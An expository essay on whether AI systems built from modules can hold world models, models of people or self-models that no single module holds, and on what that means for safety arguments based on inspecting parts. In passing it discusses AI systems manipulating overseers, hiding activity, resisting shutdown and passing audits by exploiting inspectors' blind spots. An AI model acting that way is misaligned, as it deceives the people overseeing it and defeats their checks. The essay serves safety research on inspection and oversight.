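# World models distributed across modules that individually lack them

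## The claim that a system is safe because none of its parts models the world

Engineers often build an AI system out of several programs that work together. A delivery company might connect a program that recognises objects in camera images, a program that computes routes, a database of past orders and a language model that answers customers. Each of these is a *module*, a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and internal state. Another part, the *orchestrator*, determines which module runs next, on what input, and what happens to the result. Programmers may write the orchestrator's rules by hand, or it may be a trained network.

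A *world model* is stored or computed structure from which a simple procedure can extract the state of some part of the world, or the effect of acting on it. A street map showing live traffic is an example. Two kinds of world model matter enough in AI safety to have their own names. A *model of people* represents what particular humans, or humans in general, believe, want or will do. A *self-model* represents the system's own parts, abilities, situation and effects.

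Safety researchers have proposed several times to make a powerful system less dangerous by keeping one or more of these models out of it. The idea is attractive because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable machine has the right goals, but engineers have some hope of controlling what information goes into it. For a system of many modules, the idea suggests examining each module separately and judging the whole system safe if none contains a dangerous model. This test is sound only if an assembled system cannot contain a model that all of its modules lack.

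In an invented example, a dispatch system has an orchestrator that sends vehicles either over a river bridge or round by a longer road. There is one switch on the north bank and one on the south, and the bridge is passable exactly when both are up or both are down. One module reports the position of the north switch, and another reports the position of the south switch. A log records when each past vehicle left, who asked for it, which way it went and whether it arrived. The switches change often, so the log doesn't show whether the bridge is passable now. Neither switch module has that information either, because each reads only one switch. The system as a whole may or may not have it.

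### The argument and the dangers it covers

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Certain dangerous kinds of behaviour require a model of the world, of people or of the system itself.
2. No module in the system contains such a model.
3. Therefore the system cannot behave in those ways.

The argument moves from evidence about modules to a conclusion about the system, so it also relies on the unstated premise that a system has no world model unless one of its modules has it.

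The danger of a broad world model is that a system could use it for long-range planning. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described the sequence he feared, in which a superintelligent system gains broad knowledge of the world, develops explicit long-range goals, draws up plans of global scope and finds effective means to carry them out. A system that never received that knowledge could not get far in this sequence, because a specific plan for acting on the outside world has to contain a great deal of contingent information, such as names, places and prices.

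The danger of a system that models people is manipulation. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the fullest case for avoiding such models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They argue that a system that can infer which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook can more easily break into secured systems, hide its activity from overseers and manipulate them outright. They also argue that a small error in building a system that models people accurately could produce one that uses its model against them.

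A system needs a self-model to plan how to avoid being shut down or retrained. It must represent somewhere that its operators can do these things to it, and what would stop them. But behaviour that protects a system can also arise without a plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that software best avoids being discarded by providing valuable services without disrupting its own operation. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and traces them to local incentives. Removing the self-model would therefore remove calculated evasion but leave whatever resistance to change selection had already favoured.

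### Where the claim comes from

The written sources are more cautious than the argument above. Most of them are about a single AI system whose designers leave something out, and do not discuss modules.

Kumar and Garrabrant base much of their argument on audits. Suppose a system designs the transit network for a new city, and engineers use their judgement to inspect the design before it is built. If the system has a model of what people approve of, a design may pass because it is good or because it suits the inspectors, and the inspection is a poor way to tell which. Passing is stronger evidence of a good design when the system has no such model. Modelling people raises the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the human judgement meant to check them.

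Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving human models out of a system does not end the problem. Engineers who find a flaw will reject the design, debug the system and run it again, and over many rounds this process favours designs that get past the inspectors. They expect this pressure to be weaker than pressure inside the system. It is still a problem for a modular system, because repeated testing and repair could fit the design to the inspectors' blind spots even if no module contains a model of people. They also point out that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. They describe their arguments as "not intended to be decisive" and ask for more research on safety without human models.

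Rohin Shah and Garrabrant discussed the proposal in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). According to Shah's summary, the main counterargument is that keeping the system ignorant of people would mean giving up oversight of its reasoning, because a system overseen in that way would probably learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. That oversight might contribute more to safety than the system's ignorance of people would.

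Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, is more restrictive. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. The behaviorist kind may be superb at reasoning about materials and machines, but its designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The restriction covers the minds of users, programmers and distant superintelligences, and possibly the AI's own. Yudkowsky hopes it would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers and make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". He does not offer it as a substitute for other safety work, since most of the problem of corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) would still need solving.

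Arbital's requirements show how hard it is to keep a model out. One is a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human, including when it models something that humans have partly affected, which covers most of the built world. Even in a variant where the designers know every algorithm in the system and the class of models each can form, Yudkowsky wants protection against the system "spilling over" and creating human models somewhere else, and he considers an approved list of topics safe only if nothing evades it, "even emergently". So from the start, the proposal included a version of the worry about models outside the inspected parts.

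Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the Arbital entry that he could hardly imagine people accepting such a large loss of usefulness, and he doubted that accepting it would help much. He argued that if a system is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and it will cause trouble one way or another. The same objection applies to a modular system whose only safeguard is the absence of a model, because that safeguard fails if there is even one way for the model to form.

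Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes STEM AI, a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. During training, engineers use tools for inspecting the model's internals to check that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. Without a detailed picture of human behaviour, such a model would be less able to trick people. Hubinger adds that the sandbox is not quite sufficient, because a model that considers only permitted things could still create models that consider forbidden ones. A guarantee about the first model does not automatically extend to those it creates. Hubinger also notes that a system whose safety depends on never thinking about humans cannot help align AI to them.

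Drexler's 2015 report comes closest to the strong form because its finished product is a set of combined parts. The procedure starts from a capable AI whose contents nobody can read. Engineers have it produce the most compact program that can still learn as broadly as the original (the "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length). Compression tends to discard vocabulary, history and similar facts because they take up space and are easy to teach later. The engineers then teach copies of the nearly empty learner measured amounts of specialised knowledge. They can restore each copy to a saved state between tasks so that it does not accumulate information from them. Finally, they link the specialists. Drexler suggests that the resulting system could be highly capable but lack the characteristics that "strong, risky AI agency" requires.

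Drexler comes close to making this three-step argument when he proposes combining specialists, but he recognizes the gap in it. He immediately warns of "composing safe components to build risky systems" and says that study must turn from the components to the emergent properties of different architectures. In its announcement of the report, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published it, also calls the potential range of safe applications an open question.

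By 2019 Drexler was relying much less on the ignorance of a system's parts to make it safe. *Reframing Superintelligence* introduces Comprehensive AI Services, which describes advanced AI as a growing collection of task-focused services, including one that develops new services. In the abstract, Drexler expects services to be "informed by strong models of human (dis)approval", so he is not claiming that many narrow, ignorant tools add up to something safe, as readers sometimes think. In his plan, these models of people improve safety by flagging proposals that people would object to.

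Drexler also argues that a bounded task does not need bounded knowledge. A machine translator, for example, benefits from knowing about sport, chemistry and human motives, but however much it knows, it still only turns one string of text into another. In his account, the safety of a service comes from the limits on its task and from training that penalises wasted effort. He accepts that coupled services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and proposes to address this through the design of the whole system.

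A more recent proposal, the "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), goes further in the same direction. The paper divides an agent into intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, including inferences about hidden causes, and have as little as possible of the other two. It is meant to have a rich world model, so finding one in an audit would not indicate a problem.

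### Why the step from parts to whole needs its own argument

Only some properties of parts carry over to the whole. A wall made of red bricks is red, but a wall made of bricks light enough to lift may still be too heavy to move. The argument from modules assumes that "contains no model of X" carries over from the modules to the system, and anyone making the argument has to show that it does.

Lack of information about a subject, a closely related property, can be shown to carry over from the parts to the whole system. Drexler states the principle in a form that applies directly to modular systems: a component cannot transfer information that it does not have, whatever code the components use among themselves. Suppose that nothing in a system (no training data, input, store, or programmer-written rule) depends in any way on the contents of a certain encyclopedia article. Then no exchange among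 the modules will produce the article, except by chance, because processing can rearrange information about a subject but cannot add any. A designer who has kept a subject out of all these sources can therefore conclude that the system lacks information about it, without understanding the modules' internals.

In practice, it is hard to know that the subject is absent, because related facts support inferences about it. Drexler thinks it may be extraordinarily hard to determine how much can be inferred from samples of informal knowledge about the world, and Kumar and Garrabrant's leaking tasks are an example of the same problem.

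Being unable to determine whether X is the case is a different property, and a system can lack it even if every one of its modules has it. The dispatch system is an example. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. The bridge is passable when the switches match, so the probability that it is passable is 1/2 before any report arrives. One module's report leaves that probability at 1/2, because the other switch is still equally likely to be in either position. The two reports together show whether the switches match, so the probability becomes 1 or 0.

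The system follows Drexler's principle throughout. The north module sends only the position of the north switch, and the south module sends only the position of the south switch. The state of the bridge depends on how the two positions relate, so neither report reveals it alone, but together they determine it completely. An inspector who tested whether each module could predict the state of the bridge would find that both failed completely, and might wrongly conclude that the system had no information about it.

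Dispatching a vehicle over a bridge is very different from manipulating people, but the example refutes the general rule that a system must lack whatever all its modules lack. It doesn't settle how often real systems come to hold large and dangerous models this way, which is an empirical question. It also leaves open what the orchestrator does with the reports. If it stores them without combining them, the bridge's state is available in principle but affects nothing.

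### Which systems meet the premise

The premise that no module models the world makes sense only if it means that no module models the particular things a given dangerous behaviour would need. Taken literally, it is false of almost any useful system. A thermometer's reading represents the temperature of one small part of the world, and a table of customers and their purchases is a crude model of what those customers want.

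Plenty of existing software qualifies on that reading. A classifier that sorts X-ray images, a solver that finds the shortest route through a list of points, and a database of spare parts contain nothing usable about human psychology or the larger system around them. Engineers have connected such modules for decades, and these systems raise the question of what the whole contains without the complication that one part already has this knowledge.

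For systems built from language models, the argument from modules fails at its second step, before the question of composition arises. A language model learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote, much of it about what people do and why. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant judged an AI trained in an artificially generated environment far less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. A present-day language model can also describe what AI systems are, how companies train them and how operators shut them down. When several such models work together under an orchestrator, each has a broad model of the world and of people, along with much of the material for a self-model.

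This affects how to read the experiments, because most of them use language models. A typical design divides the facts of a problem among several models so that none has enough to answer. For example, the two switch modules in the dispatch system could be replaced with language models, each given the position of one switch. Neither could determine whether the bridge is passable, but both would contain a lot of information about bridges, vehicles and what a dispatcher is likely to want, and could apply the rule about the switches if given it. If the pair then gave the right answer, this would show that the pair contained a fact missing from each model, but each model would already have had the understanding needed to turn the two reports into an answer.

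Such a result is directly relevant to designs that try to keep a secret by dividing it among capable models. It is much weaker evidence about a system of solvers and sensors, where no module could combine the pieces. Small networks trained from scratch and hand-written controllers provide better evidence about those systems, because an experimenter can list their contents in full.

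## What it means for a whole system to hold a model that no part holds

Two inspectors could agree on everything a controller contains and still disagree about whether it contains a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that would let the inspectors settle the question by experiment. The paper defines the term for a single neural network and does not discuss systems of modules. Applying the definition to such a system therefore means extending it, mainly by changing what counts as the internal state.

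### When a state contains a model

One example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera that turns the living room into input data and a neural network that turns the data into motor commands. Partway through the calculation, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers. A floor plan of the room with the robot's position marked on it is a simplified image of the world. The network's state contains a world model if a simple function can produce the marked plan from those numbers alone.

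In symbols, α is the observation that turns the world into data, f₁ is the first part of the network's calculation, φ is the simplification that turns the world into the floor plan, and g is the function that reads the network's state. For every state w of the world, the definition requires

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

The left side derives the floor plan from the room through the camera and the network, while the right side derives it directly. The two sides only need to agree approximately, since few networks compute anything exactly.

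The main restriction in Li and colleagues' definition is that investigators must choose g and φ from classes of simple functions that they fix in advance. A common choice for g is a linear function, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. A stricter choice allows g only to pick out one of those numbers. A network trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews met even this standard, because the activation of a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. A *probe* is a small function trained to read a chosen fact from an internal state.

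The definition covers only the present state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a system could satisfy the definition and still be unable to plan. They also look at a system's internals rather than how well it performs. They would not say that a program had a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicted every position from a table of move sequences.

For a modular system, the counterpart of the network's internal state is the *joint state*, the combined states of all modules, messages and stores at one moment. Li and colleagues take the internal state at a cut through the network, so that everything the output depends on passes through the cut. The joint state must likewise include messages in transit and stores, because the output can depend on them.

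A *distributed model* is a world model that a simple function can read from the joint state but not from the state of any single module. The dispatch system has one, because a function can determine the state of the bridge by checking whether the two switch reports match.

In this small case, whether an inspector finds the bridge in the joint state depends on which functions are allowed. No weighted sum of the two switch positions is high when they match and low when they differ, so an inspector who allows only linear functions will miss the bridge, while one who allows a table with four rows will find it. A joint state also contains more numbers than any module's state, so a probe has more weights to adjust and is more likely to fit by chance. Li and colleagues suggest checking for a similar problem in single networks by replacing the first part of the network with a random function and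 seeing whether a probe does as well. The same check would make sense here.

### Learned, emergent, causal and local models

Li and colleagues add further conditions, partly to exclude trivial cases. They call a model *learned* if no comparably simple function could have read it from the input data. For instance, a linear function can recover rough geography from counts of which words occur near each other, so recovering it from a network that received those counts reveals little about the network. By this standard, the dispatch system has not learned its model of the bridge, because the switch positions are its input and the same comparison works on them directly.

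A model is *emergent* under this definition if no simple function can recover it from the output. A model of whether a bridge is passable fails this condition if the orchestrator sends vehicles over the bridge exactly when it is passable, because anyone watching the vehicles can infer the bridge's state. The model would meet the condition, but be useless, if the orchestrator sent every vehicle by the longer road, since nobody could then infer the bridge's state from the output.

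These two conditions help establish what a network's training has achieved, but they matter less for safety. A system can use a model of its operators just as well whether it was given the model or worked it out, and being visible in the output does not make a model safer.

The *causal* condition bears directly on safety. A model is causally complete if it fully determines the output, and partial if it determines some aspect of the output. Researchers showed that the neuron for reviewers' feelings meets the weaker condition by using an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the system's state. When they fixed the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The bridge model is causally complete if the orchestrator chooses routes by the state of the bridge alone, and partial if the weight of the vehicle matters too.

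If the model is distributed, changing either the north or the south report alone should send the vehicle the other way, but changing both should make no difference. An orchestrator that followed only one switch would redirect the vehicle whenever that switch's report changed, even if the other report changed too.

Finally, a *local* model holds only in some situations. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. Distributed models are probably local more often than others, because they depend on several parts being synchronized. If the south report is an hour old, comparing it with a fresh north report no longer gives the state of the bridge.

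### The bridge in bits

Information theory gives a way to say exactly how much each report contributes. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Write N and S for the positions of the north and south switches and B for the state of the bridge. With fair, independent switches, B is equally likely to be passable or not, so the uncertainty about it, H(B), is 1 bit. The information that a report gives about B is the amount by which it reduces that uncertainty:

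I(B; N) = H(B) − H(B given N) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(B; S) = H(B) − H(B given S) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(B; N, S) = H(B) − H(B given N and S) = 1 − 0 = 1

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a way to account for such cases. They divide the information that two sources give about a target into four amounts. Redundant information is available from either source. Each source may also have unique information, which the other lacks. *Synergy* is information that the sources give together and neither gives alone. The amounts satisfy three equations:

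I(B; N) = redundant + unique to N

I(B; S) = redundant + unique to S

I(B; N, S) = redundant + unique to N + unique to S + synergy

For the bridge, the left sides of the first two equations are zero. None of the four amounts can be negative, so the redundant and unique amounts are all zero, and by the third equation synergy is the whole 1 bit.

This clean result depends on both switches being fair. Suppose the south switch is up 90 per cent of the time and the north switch is still fair. A north report of "up" then makes it 90 per cent likely that the bridge is passable. The north report alone now carries about 0.53 bits, the south report alone still carries none, and synergy falls to about 0.47 bits. Modules in real systems will often carry partial information like this, so testing them one at a time will sometimes detect traces of a distributed model without showing how much information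 the whole system holds.

In most other cases, three equations are too few to fix four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and they disagree about which to use. In an example adapted from Williams and Beer, a vehicle in the dispatch system is equally likely to be at the depot, on the north bank or on the south bank. One module reports only whether it is on the north bank, and another only whether it is on the south bank. Together the reports locate the vehicle, providing about 1.58 bits of information, while each alone provides about 0.92. Williams and Beer's measure puts the synergy at 1/3 of a bit. Another common measure sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which puts the synergy for the same reports at 2/3 of a bit.

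Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. (Li and colleagues use "emergent" differently.) They acknowledge that the theory does not specify what the parts are, which is a problem for the argument from modules. An engineer can put both switch readers into one program, which then has the whole bit, or split that program into two, neither of which has any of it. Splitting the program lets a system that failed a module-by-module inspection pass, even though it can do exactly what it did before.

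### Information that nobody has put together

So far the bridge's state is available only in principle. Computer scientists faced the same situation in the 1980s as they looked for ways to reason about networks of processors. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything that any member knows would know the fact, whether or not such a person exists.

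In the technical sense used here, a processor knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation compatible with the processor's view, which is roughly what the processor has observed or stored. Suppose both switches are up. Each module's report is also compatible with a situation in which the other switch is down, so neither module knows that the bridge is passable. Only one situation is compatible with both reports, so the group has distributed knowledge that the bridge is passable.

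In Halpern and Moses's hierarchy, distributed knowledge is the weakest form of group knowledge. The stronger forms are that some member knows the fact, that every member knows it, and that it is common knowledge. They call the move from distributed knowledge to a stronger form "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock, in which several programs are each waiting for another and none can proceed. Each program's wait looks ordinary on its own, and the information that they are waiting in a circle is spread among them until a detection algorithm collects it. A designer can remove the gap between group and individual knowledge by having all processors share one memory and making their knowledge depend only on its contents. Every processor then knows whatever the group knows.

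Under the standard definition, a group's distributed knowledge can include things its members would not know after talking to each other, as Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) show in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*. For example, a group can have distributed knowledge that the bridge is passable and that the north module does not know it. No conversation could bring the north module to know both, since learning that the bridge is passable would make the second part false. The paper suggests that distributed knowledge makes better sense as the knowledge of a third party outside the system with access to every member's information. It introduces a separate operator to describe what is true after the members have shared everything. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) instead defines distributed knowledge as what the members can establish by communicating.

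In a safety inspection, it matters whether a system only contains information or can also use it as a model. An outsider with access to both switch modules could work out the state of the bridge even if the modules had no connection between them, so the information is present. For the system to have a usable model, it also needs a way to combine the modules' reports and something that acts on the result.

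Using information may also take computation, which neither distributed knowledge nor a count in bits takes into account. Halpern and Moses point out that their definition counts a processor as knowing everything that follows from its view, however hard it would be to work out. Suppose one module stores the product of two very large primes, a second stores the smaller prime, and the fact of interest is the larger one. The product alone determines the larger prime, so in bits the second module adds nothing and synergy is zero. But finding the larger prime from the product alone requires factoring, which is extremely slow for large numbers, while having both numbers reduces the task to a single division. By Li and colleagues' definition, with division as a permitted function and factoring excluded, this is a distributed model, though measuring only synergy would miss it.

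### The need for a combiner

If scattered information must be brought together before it can affect anything, perhaps a model cannot stay distributed while it is in use. The argument starts from Halpern and Moses's observation that a processor's actions can depend only on its local information. Some part of the dispatch system has to send the vehicle. If that part's choice of route depends on the state of the bridge, its inputs must carry information about the bridge, because processing cannot create that information. So, at least briefly, one part has information that had been spread over several.

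The *combiner* is whatever brings the scattered pieces together so that they can affect an action. In the dispatch system, it could be one line of the orchestrator's program that compares the two reports, produces the value "match" or "no match", uses it to pick a route, and then discards it. An inspector who read the orchestrator's code before the run would find a rule for comparing switches but no information about the bridge's state that day. If the inspector recorded the program's variables during the run, the bridge's state would appear among them for a fraction of a second.

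The combiner can be simple. Li and colleagues require that a simple function be able to read the model from the joint state, since their definition would otherwise be trivial. In a modular system, a part that computes this function is therefore enough to put the model to use. In the bridge example, a four-row table is enough. Engineers who rely on the absence of a capable combiner should first check how little capability is needed to combine the parts' states.

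The argument is weaker than it may seem, because the information that arrives in one place can be much smaller than the whole model. For example, ten modules might each store the streets of one district. To plan a journey, the orchestrator fetches the streets along a possible route, chooses a path and clears its memory. Over a year it might use every street in the city, yet no part would ever contain the whole map. A model of people could work in the same way. To take advantage of a supervisor, a system needs only the inference that matters at that moment, such as that the supervisor doesn't read the reports on Fridays. An inspector who monitors each module for a complete psychological profile may therefore never find one.

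An exception also arises when the combining happens outside the system. Electricians can wire a staircase lamp to two switches so that it lights only when the switches match. Suppose the two switch modules each control one relay in such a circuit, and the current raises a barrier at the bridge. The barrier then rises exactly when the bridge is passable, although no program has compared the reports. If the engineers count only the software as the system, no part of it ever holds the state of the bridge. If they also count the wiring, the wiring is the combiner and the argument still holds.

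People can also combine the information. A driver who reads both reports on separate screens can work out whether to cross. The repeated testing and repair that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about is a slower case. The engineers' choices combine scattered evidence about what inspectors miss and build the result into the design.

The combiner argument therefore gives inspectors a reason to focus on the points where information from several modules meets, including the orchestrator. It doesn't help them when modules send their outputs separately to people or machines outside the system's boundary.

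### The systems reply

Philosophers have argued since 1980 about whether a whole can have a mental property that its parts lack. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules to match symbols to symbols, he answers questions about a story, and native speakers cannot tell his answers from their own. He still does not understand any Chinese, and he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

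The systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument holds that the man is only one component of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise everything and do all the calculations in his head. He argues that the man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply answer that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the Chinese subsystem has only rules for which squiggle follows which, and that the systems reply assumes what it needs to prove.

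The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records several objections to Searle's rejoinder to the systems reply. Ned Block and David Cole separately argue that a man who memorised the rules would not become the system, and that the result would be more like two persons in one head. Jack Copeland's objection is the most useful here because it is purely about logic. In a variant with many people in a gymnasium, none of whom understands Chinese, he points out that it does not follow that the simulation as a whole fails to understand it. Arguing that a system has no world model because none of its modules has one makes the same mistake.

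Copeland's point removes a bad argument but leaves open whether the room understands anything. The safety question doesn't depend on the answer, because a world model in Li and colleagues' sense does not require understanding. In one of Searle's stories, a man storms out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, and the room has to answer whether he ate it. If a simple function could read "he did not eat it" from the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, the room would contain a model of that event, whether or not anything in it knew what a hamburger was. Searle's rejoinder supports this. A person who memorised the two switch reports and the comparison rule could give the right answer about the bridge, even if the words meant nothing to them.

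Searle also objects that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between are enough for a mind, then many things that nobody thinks of as having minds will turn out to have them. A loose definition of a world model has the same problem.

### The objection that anything models anything

Suppose a system consists only of a clock, and an inspector has a list of the bridge's state for every minute of last year. A function g that contains the list can take the clock's reading and return the bridge's state. With no limit on g, the clock would count as a model of the bridge, even though all the information about the bridge is in g and the clock's reading only selects an entry from the list.

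Hilary Putnam made a general version of this argument in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets it out in detail. The example compares a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its condition "A" in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and "B" in the others. Under this labelling, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. The same method would match the rock to any machine of this type that takes no input.

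Chalmers replies that a real implementation must not only match one run but also make the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise. Nothing in Putnam's labelling ensures that the rock would have gone from A to B if a cloud had passed over. Chalmers then shows that this requirement is still too weak, because any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings can meet it for every machine without inputs. The settings can stand for all the runs that did not happen. His eventual solution uses machines whose states have several components and requires the causal relations among the physical system's parts to match the relations among those components.

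The objection has returned in research on neural networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm, then test the match by intervening on those states. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted matching function can map any network to any algorithm. They also matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task. They got a perfect score on a test of whether interventions had the effects the algorithm predicts, although the models could not do the task. So intervening does not answer the objection if the investigator can choose any matching function.

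Allowing only linear functions blocks this proof, but it also excludes non-linear encodings, and there is good evidence that networks encode some information that way. As the bridge example shows, non-linear relations can be very ordinary. For a modular system, it seems better to allow only functions that a plausible combiner could compute. That standard easily allows a comparison of two switches, but not a year-long list of the bridge's past states.

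Another restriction is that each variable of the algorithm must correspond to its own group of variables in the network, with no overlap between groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe this strict form of matching in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Their example is a small network that checks whether two inputs match, whether two others match, and whether those two results match. In its first layer, the answer for the first pair is spread over two units. When each input is 0 or 1, one unit is active only if the first input is larger and the other only if the second is larger, so the inputs match exactly when the two units are equal. If the inputs are fair and independent, each unit alone carries about 0.31 bits about whether they match, and together the units carry the full bit. This variable passes a demanding test even though it is spread over several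 parts, so the triviality objection is no reason to dismiss distributed models in general.

Simple functions can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a singular or plural subject. The neuron registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. Yet an investigator can find a linear function that links this neuron to the direction in the network's state that controls the verb. Interventions through that function will make it look as if the subject's gender decides between "is" and "are". In experiments, the team found false features of this kind in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

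An inspector who examines a system's joint state can easily mistake stored information for information the system uses, because the joint state includes every store and message whether or not anything uses them. For example, a dispatch system's log records who asked for each vehicle. A fitted function could link those names to the setting that controls the route, and intervening through that function might change routes as if the system treated customers differently according to who they are. That would look like evidence that the system models people, but the inspector would still have to show that the names reach the routing decision when the system runs normally. If programmers wrote the connections by hand, the inspector may only need to check which parts read the log.

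## What a system's competence proves about its model

Inspectors can learn about a system's world model from its behavior as well as from its joint state. If a dispatch system gets vehicles to their destinations whatever the orders, something in it must carry information about the roads. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this intuition in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that an investigator who knows only how a sufficiently capable agent would act, given various goals, can work out how its environment responds to actions.

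### Environment, goals and failure rate

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes one of at least two actions. The environment then moves to the next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent can reach any state from any other. Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A world model here means an estimate of P, within a known error, for every s, a and s′. This is more than Li and colleagues' definition requires, since it includes the effects of actions and an agent could plan with it.

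The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can also form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*, n. A composite goal offers several sequences and is achieved if the agent completes any of them. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

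A *policy* is the rule that takes the history so far and the goal and returns the next action. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. Because the measure is relative, a low chance of success doesn't count against the agent when no policy could do much better.

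### Either-or questions

Suppose a vehicle leaving the depot by the longer road gets through with probability 0.7 and otherwise has to turn back. An investigator who doesn't know this figure gives the dispatch system a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can switch on a green lamp and then get a vehicle through at most k times in ten attempts, or switch on a red lamp and then get one through more than k times in ten attempts. The lamp doesn't affect the traffic and only shows which alternative the system has chosen.

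Once the attempts begin, the system cannot influence how many succeed, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative at the start. The probability of at most six successes is 0.35, and the probability of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect system chooses red for every k up to 6 and green from 7 onwards. The investigator raises k until the colour changes, learns that the median number of successes in ten attempts is 7, and estimates P as about 0.7. The investigator needs to see only the system's first action, so no vehicle has to leave the depot.

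The estimate of P is less precise when the system is imperfect. With δ = 0.5, the system may choose the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. The change from red to green could then come at 6, 7 or 8, so the investigator can only place P between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Each attempt adds two links to the chain, one for sending a vehicle from the depot and one for the result. With the lamp, ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

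|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

The formula comes from the spread of repeated trials. In N attempts, the number of successes has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1−P)). The one-sided Chebyshev inequality implies that the agent must switch within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing by N turns this distance into an error in P, and substituting N = (n−1)/2 gives the bound.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.71 at n = 2, which is useless because any estimate between 0 and 1 is already within 0.5 of the truth. The bound falls to 0.1 at n = 51, which allows 25 attempts. Greater depth can offset a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.32 at n = 51 and falls to 0.1 at n = 501. An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible on very long chains of goals must still have accurate information about its environment.

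The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at n = 51 and δ = 0 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the estimate could be zero. A system could therefore meet a demanding standard of competence without any information about an accident that happens once in a hundred trips.

The questions are also unwieldy. The goal with ten attempts, written out in full, lists 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals with only two chains are enough. For example, the investigator can ask the system to choose between getting r vehicles through in a row and having a single vehicle turn back. If P = 0.7, the probability is 0.34 for three successes in a row, 0.30 for a single failure, and 0.24 for four successes in a row. A perfect system therefore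 chooses the run of successes when r is 3 and the failure when r is 4, and from these choices the investigator can infer that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each length. They queried the agents with goals of increasing depth and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

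Raising the depth setting from 10 to 600 lowered the average error from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps. Deeper questions helped the poorly trained agents little, presumably because those agents had poor information about the environment.

None of these agents met the theorem's conditions. Each failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error when the agents' average failure rate was low. This matters because real systems often do most tasks very well but fail badly at a few.

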